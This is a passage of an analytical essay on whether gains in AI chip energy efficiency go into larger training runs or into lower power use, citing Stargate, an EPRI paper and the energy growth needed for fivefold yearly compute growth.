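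Stargate is weak evidence, however. OpenAI and its partners announced it in the same month, so they had almost certainly planned it before they could react to DeepSeek. The cloud companies' spending was also rising quickly before 2025. Demand for AI grew along with efficiency and could have caused the growth in spending by itself.

The EPRI paper gives a reason to expect less reinvestment of efficiency gains in larger training runs. A larger run also needs a larger model, more training data and preliminary experiments at a similar scale, all of which take time to prepare. If this preparation limits how fast runs can grow, a sudden jump in chip efficiency would reduce power use for a while instead of raising compute. Training compute grew at a fairly steady rate through several generations of chips, which is some evidence for this view.

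How much of an efficiency gain an operator uses for more training compute probably depends on what it is short of. At a site with a fixed grid connection, the operator turns every gain in FLOP per joule into extra training compute, because it has no other way to get more. Where power is easy to get, a chip's price per FLOP matters more than its energy use, since electricity is only about a tenth of the cost. An operator short of training data or good ideas for larger models has the most reason to use the gain to cut power use.

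A slower rise in chip efficiency would make the trend much harder to sustain. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the energy used in training must grow 3.6-fold a year if efficiency rises by 40% a year, and fivefold if conventional chips reach their physical limit and efficiency stops rising.
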